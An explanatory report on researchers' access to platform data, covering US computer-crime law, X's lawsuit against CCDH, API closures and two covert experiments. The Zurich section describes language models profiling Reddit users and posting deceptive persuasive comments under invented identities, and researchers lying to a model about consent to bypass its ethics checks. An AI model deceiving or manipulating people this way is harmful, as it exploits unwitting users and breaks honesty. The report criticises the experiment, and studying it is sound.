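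Prosecutors and companies argued that anyone who broke a website's terms had exceeded their authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2008 a jury accepted this argument and convicted Lori Drew, a Missouri woman involved in creating a false MySpace profile to deceive a teenage girl, because MySpace's terms banned false profiles. The judge overturned the conviction the next year, partly because treating a breach of terms as a crime could make criminals of ordinary users who had never read them. Appeals courts in different parts of the country later interpreted the Act in conflicting ways.

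This uncertainty particularly affected people who study discrimination. To find out whether a hiring website treats women worse than men, a researcher might create pairs of false profiles that differ only in gender, but the site's terms usually forbid false profiles. In 2016 a group of academics and a media company sued the government in a case that became *Sandvig v. Barr*, arguing that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution under that law. But other judges did not have to follow the ruling, because it came from a trial court.

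The Supreme Court took up the Act the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had searched a licence plate database for money, though he was allowed to use it only for police work. The court ruled 6 to 3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain. It did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

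Scraping public pages is therefore much safer than it was. In 2022 a federal appeals court in California applied *Van Buren* and found that the company hiQ Labs probably did not violate the CFAA by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Scraping pages behind a login is riskier. The same court ruled in 2016 that Power Ventures, whose software collected users' Facebook data with their consent, broke the Act by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Ad Observer also had users' consent and a letter from Facebook telling it to stop, but it only copied ads that volunteers' browsers had already loaded.

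In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or fix a security flaw. They must try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. Someone studying political ads or hate speech is not usually looking for a security flaw, so this protection would rarely help them. Under another, more useful part of the policy, breaking a website's terms, for example by creating fictional accounts on a hiring site, is not enough by itself to justify charges. But the department can change the policy at any time, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing.

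Breaking a contract can also be expensive, even when it is not a crime. LinkedIn eventually won its contract claim against hiQ, and the case ended in December 2022 with a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop scraping. Since November 2024, X's terms have required anyone who accesses more than a million posts in a day to pay $15,000 for each additional million. A researcher who collected 4.5 million posts in a day, about as many as Vosoughi's team used in 2018, could face a claim of more than $50,000. It is not clear that a court would enforce such a term against an academic, but few academics could afford to fight the claim in court.

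### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that publishes reports on hateful and false content and urges platforms to remove it. In February 2023 it reported that ten accounts Elon Musk had allowed back onto Twitter could earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. The company renamed itself X that July and sued CCDH at the end of the month.

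The suit concerned two ways of getting data, according to the court's ruling (FindLaw, *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike*). CCDH said in its report that it had used a scraping tool to gather the ten accounts' posts, which X called a breach of its terms. X also accused CCDH of using another nonprofit's login to Brandwatch, a company that analyses posts under a contract with X. The CFAA claim was about the Brandwatch data, not the scraping. X said at least eight advertisers had paused spending after seeing CCDH's work, and put its losses at tens of millions of dollars.

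Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case on March 25, 2024. He dismissed the contract claims under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts quickly end weak lawsuits aimed at speech on public issues. X's main losses came from advertisers' reactions to what CCDH had published, not from the collection of posts. A company seeking compensation for damage to its reputation would normally sue for defamation and have to prove the statements false. Breyer said X wanted "to have it both ways" by seeking such damages without claiming defamation (Fortune, 2024).

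The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in court. It says X's claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act failed because X had not shown the kind of loss the Act covers, such as damage to its computers or data.

Breyer did not rule that researchers may ignore a ban on scraping. The case would be different if a company asked for the cost of handling the extra traffic, or for a court order to stop the scraping. EFF (2024), the Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union want the appeals court to go further. They argue in a joint brief that California courts should refuse to enforce such a ban against research that informs the public.

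X appealed, arguing that its claims are about data security, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*. That argument is more plausible for the borrowed Brandwatch login than for posts that anyone could read. The appeals court heard the case on September 30, 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* lists the case as awaiting a decision.

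Even a weak lawsuit can do lasting damage. X also sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported on ads appearing next to pro-Nazi posts. In December 2025 an appeals court let X pursue related cases in Ireland and Singapore, and Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars on the litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Most US states have anti-SLAPP laws, but Lancieri and colleagues warn that these laws offer uneven protection, especially for academics.

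### Government pressure since 2025

In 2021 the FTC defended researchers against Facebook. But in May 2025, under President Trump's second administration, it demanded documents from Media Matters, a critic of X, as part of an inquiry into whether watchdogs and advertisers had organised illegal boycotts. A federal judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

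On December 23, 2025, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressuring American platforms to censor Americans. They included Imran Ahmed, CCDH's British chief executive and a permanent U.S. resident, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Ahmed sued on December 24, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him the following day.

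The government also cut funding. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation cancelled grants for misinformation research. According to Jackson (2025), in *The Past, Present, and Future of the US Information Integrity Field*, these cuts, the closure of the US foreign aid agency and the State Department's retreat from democracy programmes left a gap too large for other funders to fill.

The government took these measures because it objected to the groups' influence on what platforms removed and where advertisers spent money, not to how the groups had collected their data. A researcher who follows every platform's terms could still lose a grant or a visa.

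### The proposed safe harbor for platform research

The Knight Institute had tried to prevent disputes like NYU's three years before the accounts closed. In August 2018 it asked Facebook to add a safe harbor for journalists and researchers to its terms of service. The safe harbor would let them collect public information automatically and use temporary research accounts, both of which Facebook normally banned. To qualify, a project would have to aim to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and would have to protect users' privacy and the platform's integrity.

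Kogan's work for SCL would have failed the first condition, because he was building voter profiles for a private client. But Facebook might not have learned this until after he had collected the data. The proposal relied on researchers to follow the rules and on the company to act against those who did not, so it offered less protection against dishonest researchers than advance vetting would.

Facebook replied that journalists and researchers helped hold it accountable, and acknowledged that its limits on data use sometimes hindered their work. It negotiated with the institute but did not adopt the proposal, which more than 200 researchers supported in a 2019 letter. In 2021, just after Levine's letter rejected the argument that Facebook's FTC order required it to shut down even careful research, Alex Abdo, the institute's litigation director, said Facebook had made that argument from the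 outset.

Edelson asked Congress to create a legal safe harbor. In December 2021 a group of senators proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Two of them, Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar, had signed the letter questioning Facebook about the NYU accounts. The bill would require platforms to share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved, and would let the FTC require platforms to publish some datasets. Versions introduced in 2022 and 2023 would also have protected researchers from legal liability for collecting platform data automatically, if they followed privacy rules. Congress passed neither, and supporters reintroduced the bill in the Senate on January 7, 2026.

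AlgorithmWatch gave up because it feared a lawsuit, so legal protection would have helped it. Facebook never sued Edelson and McCoy, but they lost their data when it closed their accounts, which it could do without going to court. Protection from lawsuits would not have been enough for them. Researchers who later sought similar protection for testing AI models therefore asked companies to promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts.

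## How did Reddit and the Linux project respond to covert experiments?

Ad Observer's users knew they were helping researchers, but in two other projects, university teams secretly experimented on people without their consent. In 2020, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the developers who maintain Linux. The developers responded by banning contributions from the whole university. From late 2024 to early 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written arguments on Reddit under invented identities. Reddit banned the team's accounts and threatened legal action. It later tightened its rules for other researchers too, but mostly gave other reasons.

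### AI accounts on r/changemyview

Volunteer moderators run Reddit's forums, which are called subreddits. On r/changemyview, which has nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose mind changes awards the successful commenter a "delta". The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments.

The Zurich team wanted to know whether AI could persuade people who did not know they were in a study. Earlier experiments had mostly used paid participants who knew someone was observing them. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft paper the team released without its names, describes how it produced each comment:

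1. A language model discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The team randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For "community aligned" replies, the team used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.
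3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A semi-automated account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes so that it would not appear suspiciously fast.

A researcher also checked every comment for harmful content, but the models still invented life stories. According to CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the post in which the moderators revealed the experiment, one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

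The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas in about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The draft instead reports how often the AI's reply earned a delta on 478 of the 1,061 posts the team replied to, excluding those that later disappeared.

| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
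|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI replies did three to six times as well as human ones. Profiling the posters to personalise replies was the most intrusive part of the study, but it made no detectable difference to how well the replies did.

The comparison with humans is somewhat biased in the AI's favour, because each AI reply was chosen as the best of 16 before anyone saw it, while the human figure includes every direct reply, however careless. The draft partly addresses this by comparing the AI with experienced users who had earned at least 30 deltas. The generic replies still did better than about 96% of these users, and the personalised replies did better than about 98%.

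A bigger problem is that the team excluded deleted posts, which made up 583 of its 1,061, or 55%. Moderators on r/changemyview remove posts when the poster seems unwilling to reconsider, so the remaining posters may have been unusually easy to persuade. It is unclear from the draft whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts. If it doesn't, the true gap is probably smaller. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) pointed out that some of the "human" comments may also have come from people using AI. Deltas record what people said that day, so they don't show whether people still held the new view a month later.

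According to the draft, no user raised a concern that the comments might be AI-generated. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the team came forward, although it did not know they belonged to an experiment (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

### What the Zurich ethics committee had approved

According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university's account is more complicated. In April 2024 the team asked a faculty committee to review a project of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse". One study would use AI agents in online forums. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the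 platform's rules.

The team did not follow this advice, and could hardly have done so without redesigning the study, because the forum banned undisclosed AI. The committee's recommendations were not legally binding, and the university said the researchers themselves were responsible for carrying out the project.

The moderators also wrote that, during the experiment, the team switched from the value-based arguments it had described to personalised ones without first consulting the committee. The researchers had told them that the committee could review a group of studies before the details of each were settled. The committee may therefore never have considered whether a model should profile users or pose as a rape survivor.

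### How the moderators, the university and Reddit responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The moderators complained formally to the university and asked it to apologise, review how the study had been approved, discourage publication and require researchers to get moderators' permission before experimenting on users.

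The committee's chair replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning and that the committee would be stricter in future, including by coordinating with communities before experiments. But the university wrote that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the study's risks were "minimal" and its insights important. The committee had no legal power to stop publication.

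The moderators told the forum's members on April 26. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said that Reddit was sending the university and the researchers formal legal demands. Reddit banned all the accounts. The researchers then apologised again, decided not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The Atlantic reported that one of them had told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

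The university said the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish, but for more than a month they had refused the moderators' request to do just that. They seem to have changed their minds because of the publicity and Reddit's legal threat, not the complaint.

The moderators wanted the results suppressed so that other researchers would have less reason to copy the method. Suppressing them also means that nobody can properly check the draft's striking figures. Other scientists have learned much about AI persuasion without deceiving a forum. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes a paper in *Science* that reported three experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. Arguments packed with information worked best, but the most persuasive ones tended to be the least accurate. Experiments with informed participants cannot show whether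 a real community would notice hidden bots, which was the best argument for the Zurich design. The moderators say they would have refused this particular study, but the researchers could have asked them whether members might accept a period in which some comments came from AI.

### What Reddit changed for other researchers

Reddit explicitly linked one change to the experiment. Its spokesperson told Research Live that the company had refined its automated tools for finding similar accounts because of the incident. This change need not affect anyone who only reads and analyses posts.

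On May 5, 2025, a week after Lee's statement, chief executive Steve Huffman announced that outside services would help Reddit verify that users were human. In *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify*, Gülen (2025) presented this as a response to the experiment. In the passage Social Media Today quotes, Huffman gave two other reasons, keeping Reddit human and meeting "evolving regulatory requirements". Given the timing, the experiment probably had some influence on the decision, but Reddit would have needed age checks in some countries anyway.

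The more important change for researchers came in November 2025, when Reddit stopped letting people set up their own API access. Its *Responsible Builder Policy* now requires everyone to get approval before using the API. The policy's section on researchers covers academics at accredited universities and participants in Reddit's own research programme, so freelance journalists and small nonprofits have no obvious way to apply as researchers outside that programme.

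The policy forbids inferring users' sensitive characteristics, such as health or political affiliation. This would have prohibited the Zurich team's profiling. Read literally, it would also prohibit a study that only estimates how often left-wing and right-wing users talk to each other. The policy does not mention the Zurich experiment. Approval rules would probably not have prevented that experiment, since the team was already willing to break Reddit's rules.

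Reddit continued to tighten access in 2026. In March it announced labels for permitted bots and human verification for suspicious accounts, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). It later clarified its rules, repeating its ban on scraping without permission and prohibiting the use of scripts or AI to create accounts. It said it wanted to remain a place for "authentic human conversation" and did not cite the experiment. In August it said it would also gradually restrict new API requests, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026).

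Researchers had trouble getting Reddit data even before the Zurich experiment. Reddit began charging for large-scale API use in 2023. Staff of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab wrote in Fast Company Middle East that Reddit left their data request unanswered for months, until they used a personal connection at the company. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) discussed researchers' access to Reddit in an August letter, three months before the experiment began.

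Reddit announced plans for a research programme in May 2024. A speaker at an October 2025 conference said the programme had failed to materialise, according to *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (Snurb, 2025). *Reddit for Researchers beta program is growing*, by OpenMined, which supplies the programme's privacy technology, reports that dozens of researchers have joined a trial version. Their subjects include political discussion across party lines, so Reddit seems to allow some research inside the programme that its general policy could forbid. Dozens is still very few compared with the thousands of academics who might want to study the site.

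### The Minnesota experiment on Linux

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers and all Android phones. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, by email. Experienced developers known as maintainers review patches and decide which to accept.

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get a security flaw past Linux's reviewers. Using false names, they submitted a handful of patches that appeared to fix small bugs but were meant to introduce worse ones. They called such patches "hypocrite commits". They planned to warn any maintainer who approved one before the flaw could enter Linux, and they said that none of the flaws had entered it.

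Developers criticised the study that autumn, when Wu and Lu announced their paper. Wu and Lu had not sought ethics review beforehand because they did not consider the study research on people. When they later asked the university's ethics board, it agreed and gave them a letter of exemption. A leading security conference accepted the paper.

In April 2021, a doctoral student in Lu's group submitted new patches that maintainers found useless or wrong. The student was not an author of the paper, and the group said the patches came from an unrelated bug-finding tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, suspected another experiment. He wrote that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on", banned contributions from the entire university and proposed removing 190 of its earlier patches.

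The university's computer science department suspended the research within a day. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. In May, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of elected kernel developers, reported on a review of 435 past contributions from the university. Most were sound, but 39 needed fixing. Reviewers had caught or ignored all the faulty patches from the covert experiment. The board wanted an experienced developer at the university to check patches before anyone submitted them, and warned that contributions would be poorly received until this happened.

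The ban covered every student and employee of a large university, including people who had no part in the experiment. Some of the patches under suspicion were older than Lu's research group, and the group said that even the patches that provoked the ban were honest work. Other developers had to spend time re-examining code that was mostly fine.

Still, maintainers had some reason to punish the whole institution. The university's ethics board had cleared the study, and months of criticism directed at the authors had produced little more than an exemption letter. Banning everyone at the university got the department to act in a day. The ban also harmed outside research less than a platform's closure would, because people at Minnesota could still download and study Linux's code, but could no longer contribute to it.

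In 2022 the kernel's developers adopted written guidelines for researchers. People may freely study the project's public code and discussions, but anyone who wants to experiment on developers' behaviour must tell the developers involved and get their explicit agreement. This rule covers what the Minnesota team did but, unlike the ban, doesn't restrict other researchers.

### Gaps in ethics review

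The Minnesota board's decision makes more sense given that US rules define a human subject as someone *about whom* a researcher obtains information. Wu and Lu said they were studying how Linux accepts patches, not the people who review them. If a board accepts that description, the study has no human subjects under the rules, even though it deceived people and took up their time.

Ethics boards also concentrate on risks to individual participants, and both experiments harmed groups. Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Cornell lab, asked whether people on r/changemyview would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025)). A loss of trust would affect even members who never saw one of the team's comments. The Zurich committee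 could therefore have missed the main harm even if it was right that few individuals faced much risk.

Communities may object even when researchers only read their posts. In 2024 a British team published a study of anonymised posts from a forum about schizophrenia. Members complained that nobody had asked for their consent, and the paper was retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*. The article also cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned ethics approval. Many of the rest were probably exempt, because ethics rules often treat public posts like published documents.

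An ethics board that reads one application and never checks on the project will also miss problems that arise before or after its review. The Zurich team changed its method after review, and the Minnesota team sought review after its experiment.

A marketing firm or a hobbyist could repeat the Zurich experiment without asking any ethics board. OpenAI has used r/changemyview posts to test how persuasive its models are, though the moderators considered its method more ethical because it used a downloaded copy of the posts and did not experiment on members. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research condemned the Zurich study in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), but thought it likely that companies were secretly running many more such experiments with even less oversight. It named no examples, and undisclosed experiments are hard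 to count.

### Safeguards without a company veto

The Coalition had a practical reason for condemning fellow researchers. It warned that ethics failures "are often used as an excuse to restrict public-interest work", and mentioned the emotional-contagion study and Cambridge Analytica. Many of its members want stronger safeguards, but not ones run by platforms, because a company could then reject a critic on ethical grounds.

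Lukito, Matias and Gilbert (2023), in *Enabling Independent Research Without Unleashing Ethics Disasters*, argued against requiring university ethics boards to approve all research. Journalists, activists and citizen scientists usually have no board to apply to, so the requirement would shut them out. Boards also struggle to keep up with new technology. The researchers had interviewed dozens of academics, journalists and civil society workers, and found that these groups already had similar habits of protecting data, considering people who might be hurt, and looking for ways to inform people or let them opt out when they could not get everyone's consent. They wanted new safeguards to build on these habits, and wanted affected communities to be paid for helping to design those safeguards.

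Any extra review favours rich institutions that can afford lawyers and data protection staff, as the EU's process for requesting platform data already does. Paying communities for their advice would add to the cost. This is a strong objection to reviewing every study in the same way, but a weaker one to extra checks on experiments that deceive people, because those are less common and can do more harm than counting public posts.

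The r/changemyview moderators made much the same distinction. They objected to the Zurich team because it had manipulated members without asking, but they told Retraction Watch that they were "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who asked first, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in. Requiring moderators' permission for such experiments costs researchers little money and gives the platform no say. But the moderators of a forum that organises harassment would refuse any study that might expose it, so researchers who only observe should not need permission.

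The Coalition also asked ethics boards, journals and peer reviewers to be more vigilant. It asked governments to make experiments on the public more transparent, whether a scientist, a company or "some random person with a large language model" runs them. A disclosure law would reach the companies that university boards cannot, and researchers would not need anyone's permission to comply. But such a law would be hard to enforce against people who hide their experiments. Reddit removed many of the Zurich accounts without realising what they were for, and the moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them.

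## Did the scandals cause the loss of access?

Reddit started charging for its data in 2023, two years before the Zurich experiment. Twitter ended free access the same year without having had a research scandal. But Facebook made its deepest cuts less than three weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. Researchers have offered four main explanations for closures like these. Companies may have feared penalties, felt constrained by privacy law, wanted to avoid criticism, or wanted to sell their data, especially for training AI. More than one explanation can apply to the same closure.

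### The main closures

| Company and date | Just before | What closed | Who kept access | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2011 | It had begun licensing posts to resellers | Public sharing of collected posts, including the archive TwapperKeeper | Resellers' paying customers | Sharing broke its API rules |
| Facebook, 2014–15 | No research scandal | Data on users' friends | Some companies with special agreements | People were surprised when friends shared their data |
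| Facebook and Instagram, 2018 | Cambridge Analytica | Open access to pages, groups and events; Instagram's older API | Approved apps and some media publishers | Protecting users' information |
| Twitter, 2018 | Cambridge Analytica, mainly about Facebook | Easy sign-up for the API; Texifter's service for academics | Approved developers and business customers | Enforcing its rules on data use |
| Twitter, 2023 | Elon Musk's purchase; the release of ChatGPT | The free API and the academic programme | Paying customers | Bots and scammers abused free access |
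| Reddit, 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | Free use by large apps and AI companies; Pushshift | Moderation tools and, in principle, researchers | Costs, and the data's value to AI companies |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2024 | No research scandal | CrowdTangle | Approved academics and nonprofits | The replacement had fuller data |

Companies can close access without a research scandal. Only the closures of 2018 came soon after one, and that scandal was mainly about Facebook. A scandal also does not always lead companies to close access. The emotional-contagion study caused an outcry in 2014, but outside researchers did not lose access to any data because of it.

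### Twitter's free API

Twitter is a useful comparison for 2018 because it faced the same privacy laws and public mood as Facebook, but the scandal was mainly about Facebook's data. Twitter confirmed in April 2018 that Kogan's company had also bought one-time access to a random sample of tweets in 2015, but these were already public. Twitter tightened its sign-up process in 2018 but kept most of its API open. In 2021 it expanded access, giving approved academics up to 10 million posts a month for free, according to *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026).

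Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In February 2023 the company announced the end of free access to its API, and Musk said that scammers were using the free API to run bots. He was also concerned about AI companies training on Twitter's posts. In December 2022 he said he had paused OpenAI's access to them, and in April 2023 he threatened to sue Microsoft for using them.

A researcher who wanted to read posts in 2023 had these options:

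| Plan | Price per month | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Academic programme, until spring 2023 | Free | 10 million |
| Free | $0 | None (it only allowed posting) |
| Basic | $100 | 10,000 |
| Pro | $5,000 | 1 million |
| Enterprise | From $42,000 | Negotiated |

The Pro plan cost $60,000 a year for a tenth of the data academics had been getting for free. In its decision to fine the company, the European Commission (2026) counted more than a hundred research projects that stopped or never started between April and November 2023. Some had European Union grants and depended on the free data. Researchers who later regained access could not fully fill the gap, because posts that matter for studies of hate speech or disinformation often disappear within weeks.

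Twitter's wish to sell data explains why it charged companies, but it doesn't explain as well why it ended the academic programme. Twitter had sold posts to businesses for years while giving them to academics, few of whom could have paid commercial prices. Musk was cutting staff and costs everywhere, and a free programme needs people to run it. He was also hostile to some of the company's critics and sued one of them, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that July.

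X's later conduct looks as much like neglect as a plan to block critics. The Digital Services Act required it to give qualifying researchers public data from August 2023, but it had no application form until November. According to Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, X told the Commission that three employees reviewed applications part-time. By May 2024, X had accepted 4.7% of applications.

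In February 2026 X replaced its monthly plans with a charge of half a cent per post read, according to *Understanding Twitter API Pricing Tiers and Alternatives* (2026), a guide from Xpoz, which sells an alternative. This makes small studies cheaper, since 10,000 posts now cost $50, but a million posts cost $5,000, and the old academic allowance would cost $50,000 a month. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) quotes X's intended uses for the new plan, which include hobby projects and commercial prototypes but not academic research.

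Researchers who study risks in the EU should soon have a better option. Under the plan that the European Commission accepted in July 2026, X has until mid-January 2027 to give eligible researchers free access and stop forbidding them to scrape public data. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) points out that X has not promised to stop blocking scrapers by technical means.

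A Berlin court has also confirmed that researchers can sue X for public data in the country where they are based, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. X is still contesting the Commission's fine, and the US government says it will support the challenge (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

### Reddit's prices and the loss of Pushshift

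Reddit was more open about wanting money. In April 2023, chief executive Steve Huffman told The New York Times that Reddit should not give valuable data to the world's largest companies for free. He said researchers would keep free access (Fortune, 2023). In June, moderators closed nearly 9,000 subreddits in protest, mostly because the new prices would force popular apps for reading Reddit to shut down. Huffman replied that Reddit had made "a business decision" and would not negotiate (Fortune, 2023).

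From July, Reddit charged $0.24 for every 1,000 API calls. Burnat and Davidson estimate that a typical research project would pay about $12,000 a year, assuming 50 million calls:

50,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.24 = $12,000

This probably overstates the cost to academics. Burnat and Davidson also report that Reddit still allowed 100 free requests a minute in 2024. A program running nonstop at that rate would make about 52 million requests in a year, so a patient researcher with a non-commercial project could often avoid paying.

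The loss of Pushshift did more damage. Pushshift was an independent archive that had copied Reddit's posts and comments for years and let anyone search them. Reddit's own API returns only about the latest 1,000 posts in a list, so it is poorly suited to historical research. In May 2023, Reddit cut Pushshift off, saying Pushshift had broken the API rules, and later restored access only for moderators. Researchers can still download copies of the archive, but these do not include new posts.

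Reddit had a real privacy complaint against Pushshift. *On TheoryOfReddit* notes that the archive kept posts after users had deleted them, was slow to handle removal requests, and helped people find messages their authors wanted gone. But Reddit could have required Pushshift to honour deletions, and its timing suggests money mattered more, because it was about to start selling the same posts. In the prospectus for its 2024 share sale, Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. It made deals with Google and OpenAI that year, and in 2025 it sued Anthropic and Perplexity, accusing them of taking posts without permission.

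Reddit has since closed more of the routes that researchers shared with AI companies. It ended self-service API access in November 2025 and closed an unofficial route in May 2026. Until then, anyone could add ".json" to a Reddit address and get the page as structured data without an account. *Why Reddit blocked unauthenticated JSON in 2026* reports that Reddit blamed scrapers and bots, and that it may close its RSS feeds next. Reddit's research programme is still small, so for most academics Huffman's promise of free access now depends on Reddit approving their application.

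### Fear of penalties

Facebook had good reason to fear a penalty when it restricted its APIs on April 4, 2018. Nine days earlier, the FTC had confirmed that it was investigating the company. Because Facebook had been under an FTC order since 2012, a privacy failure could cost it far more than a first offence would. Facebook also could not be sure what thousands of other apps had done with the data they collected.

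This explains the speed of the closure and some of its breadth. It also fits the fact that Facebook restricted some businesses as well as academics. Bruns reports that the company suspended about 200 apps and briefly banned Crimson Hexagon, one of the largest commercial firms analysing social media.

But fear of a penalty is a weaker reason for cutting off access to public posts, which anyone could read in a browser. It also can't explain the closures of 2023, because charging for access to posts doesn't make them more private, and neither Twitter nor Reddit was responding to a leak through its API.

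### Privacy law

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, applied from May 25, 2018, about seven weeks after Facebook's cuts. It allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $1.6 billion for Facebook, based on its 2017 revenue of about $40.7 billion. Companies had known the date for two years, so Facebook would probably have reviewed its APIs that spring even without a scandal.

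The law made companies more cautious but did not forbid them to help researchers. Columbia Journalism Review noted in 2019 that it does not stop a company from sharing data that doesn't reveal anyone's identity. The law also makes some allowances for scientific research, even when the data is personal. Twitter opened its free academic programme almost three years after the law took effect, which suggests that the law did not force platforms to shut researchers out.

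X's privacy argument for refusing researchers is particularly weak. Marsh and Seiling report that X rejected applicants from outside the EU on data protection grounds, although anyone could buy the same data for $5,000 a month. X had to protect Europeans' data whenever it sent that data abroad, whether to researchers or to customers.

### Bruns's argument

Axel Bruns, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology, thinks Facebook used the Cambridge Analytica scandal to obstruct researchers who might criticise it. He made the case in 2019, and in Bruns (2026), in *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse*, he still called the scandal "a convenient excuse". His argument has several parts:

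- By blaming Kogan, Facebook drew attention away from its own business, which depended on using personal data to target ads.
- The closures would not stop another Cambridge Analytica. A firm with money could buy data from a reseller or scrape it, while most academics could not afford to.
- Commercial analytics companies kept access. Texifter's chief executive said Twitter had told the company that only business uses of its data were acceptable.
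- The replacements favoured harmless research. The founders of Social Science One suggested questions that were either useful to a company or "orthogonal to company interests", and its call for proposals ruled out investigating Facebook's internal policies and decisions.
- Facebook had already shown that it would fight critics unfairly. In 2018 The New York Times revealed that it had hired a firm that tried to discredit protesters by linking them to the financier George Soros.

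Facebook stood to gain from restricting outside researchers' access to its data. NetLab UFRJ's *Transparency and Information Integrity* argues that research on disinformation and hate speech damaged platforms' reputations and attracted regulators. Researchers writing in Internet Policy Review in 2018 also saw a commercial advantage in cutting off access, because Facebook would face less competition in analysing its own users.

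Bruns's best evidence is that commercial partners kept their access, because a company worried only about privacy should worry about businesses too. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University, made the same complaint to Columbia Journalism Review. A month after applying for Facebook's advertising API, she was still waiting, while companies that made money from Facebook had access to data.

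A less sinister explanation for Facebook shutting out researchers is that it didn't value their work enough to pay for vetting, whether or not it feared their findings. Commercial partners bring in revenue, and a company can punish them for breaking the rules because they have signed a contract and have a business to lose. Academics brought Facebook little money, and checking thousands of them would have been expensive. Bruns himself quotes Justin Littman of Stanford, who thought platforms saw academic research as a liability and found it "easier to say no than to figure out how to handle it properly".

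Twitter's treatment of researchers it had chosen supports Littman. In 2018 it picked two teams from more than 230 proposals to study the health of conversation on its site. By March 2019, one team had withdrawn because it and Twitter could not agree on how to get the data. The other was still waiting when Columbia Journalism Review asked later that year. Twitter had publicised the project and gained nothing from its failure, so poor preparation is a more likely cause than fear of criticism.

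### The strongest reply to Bruns

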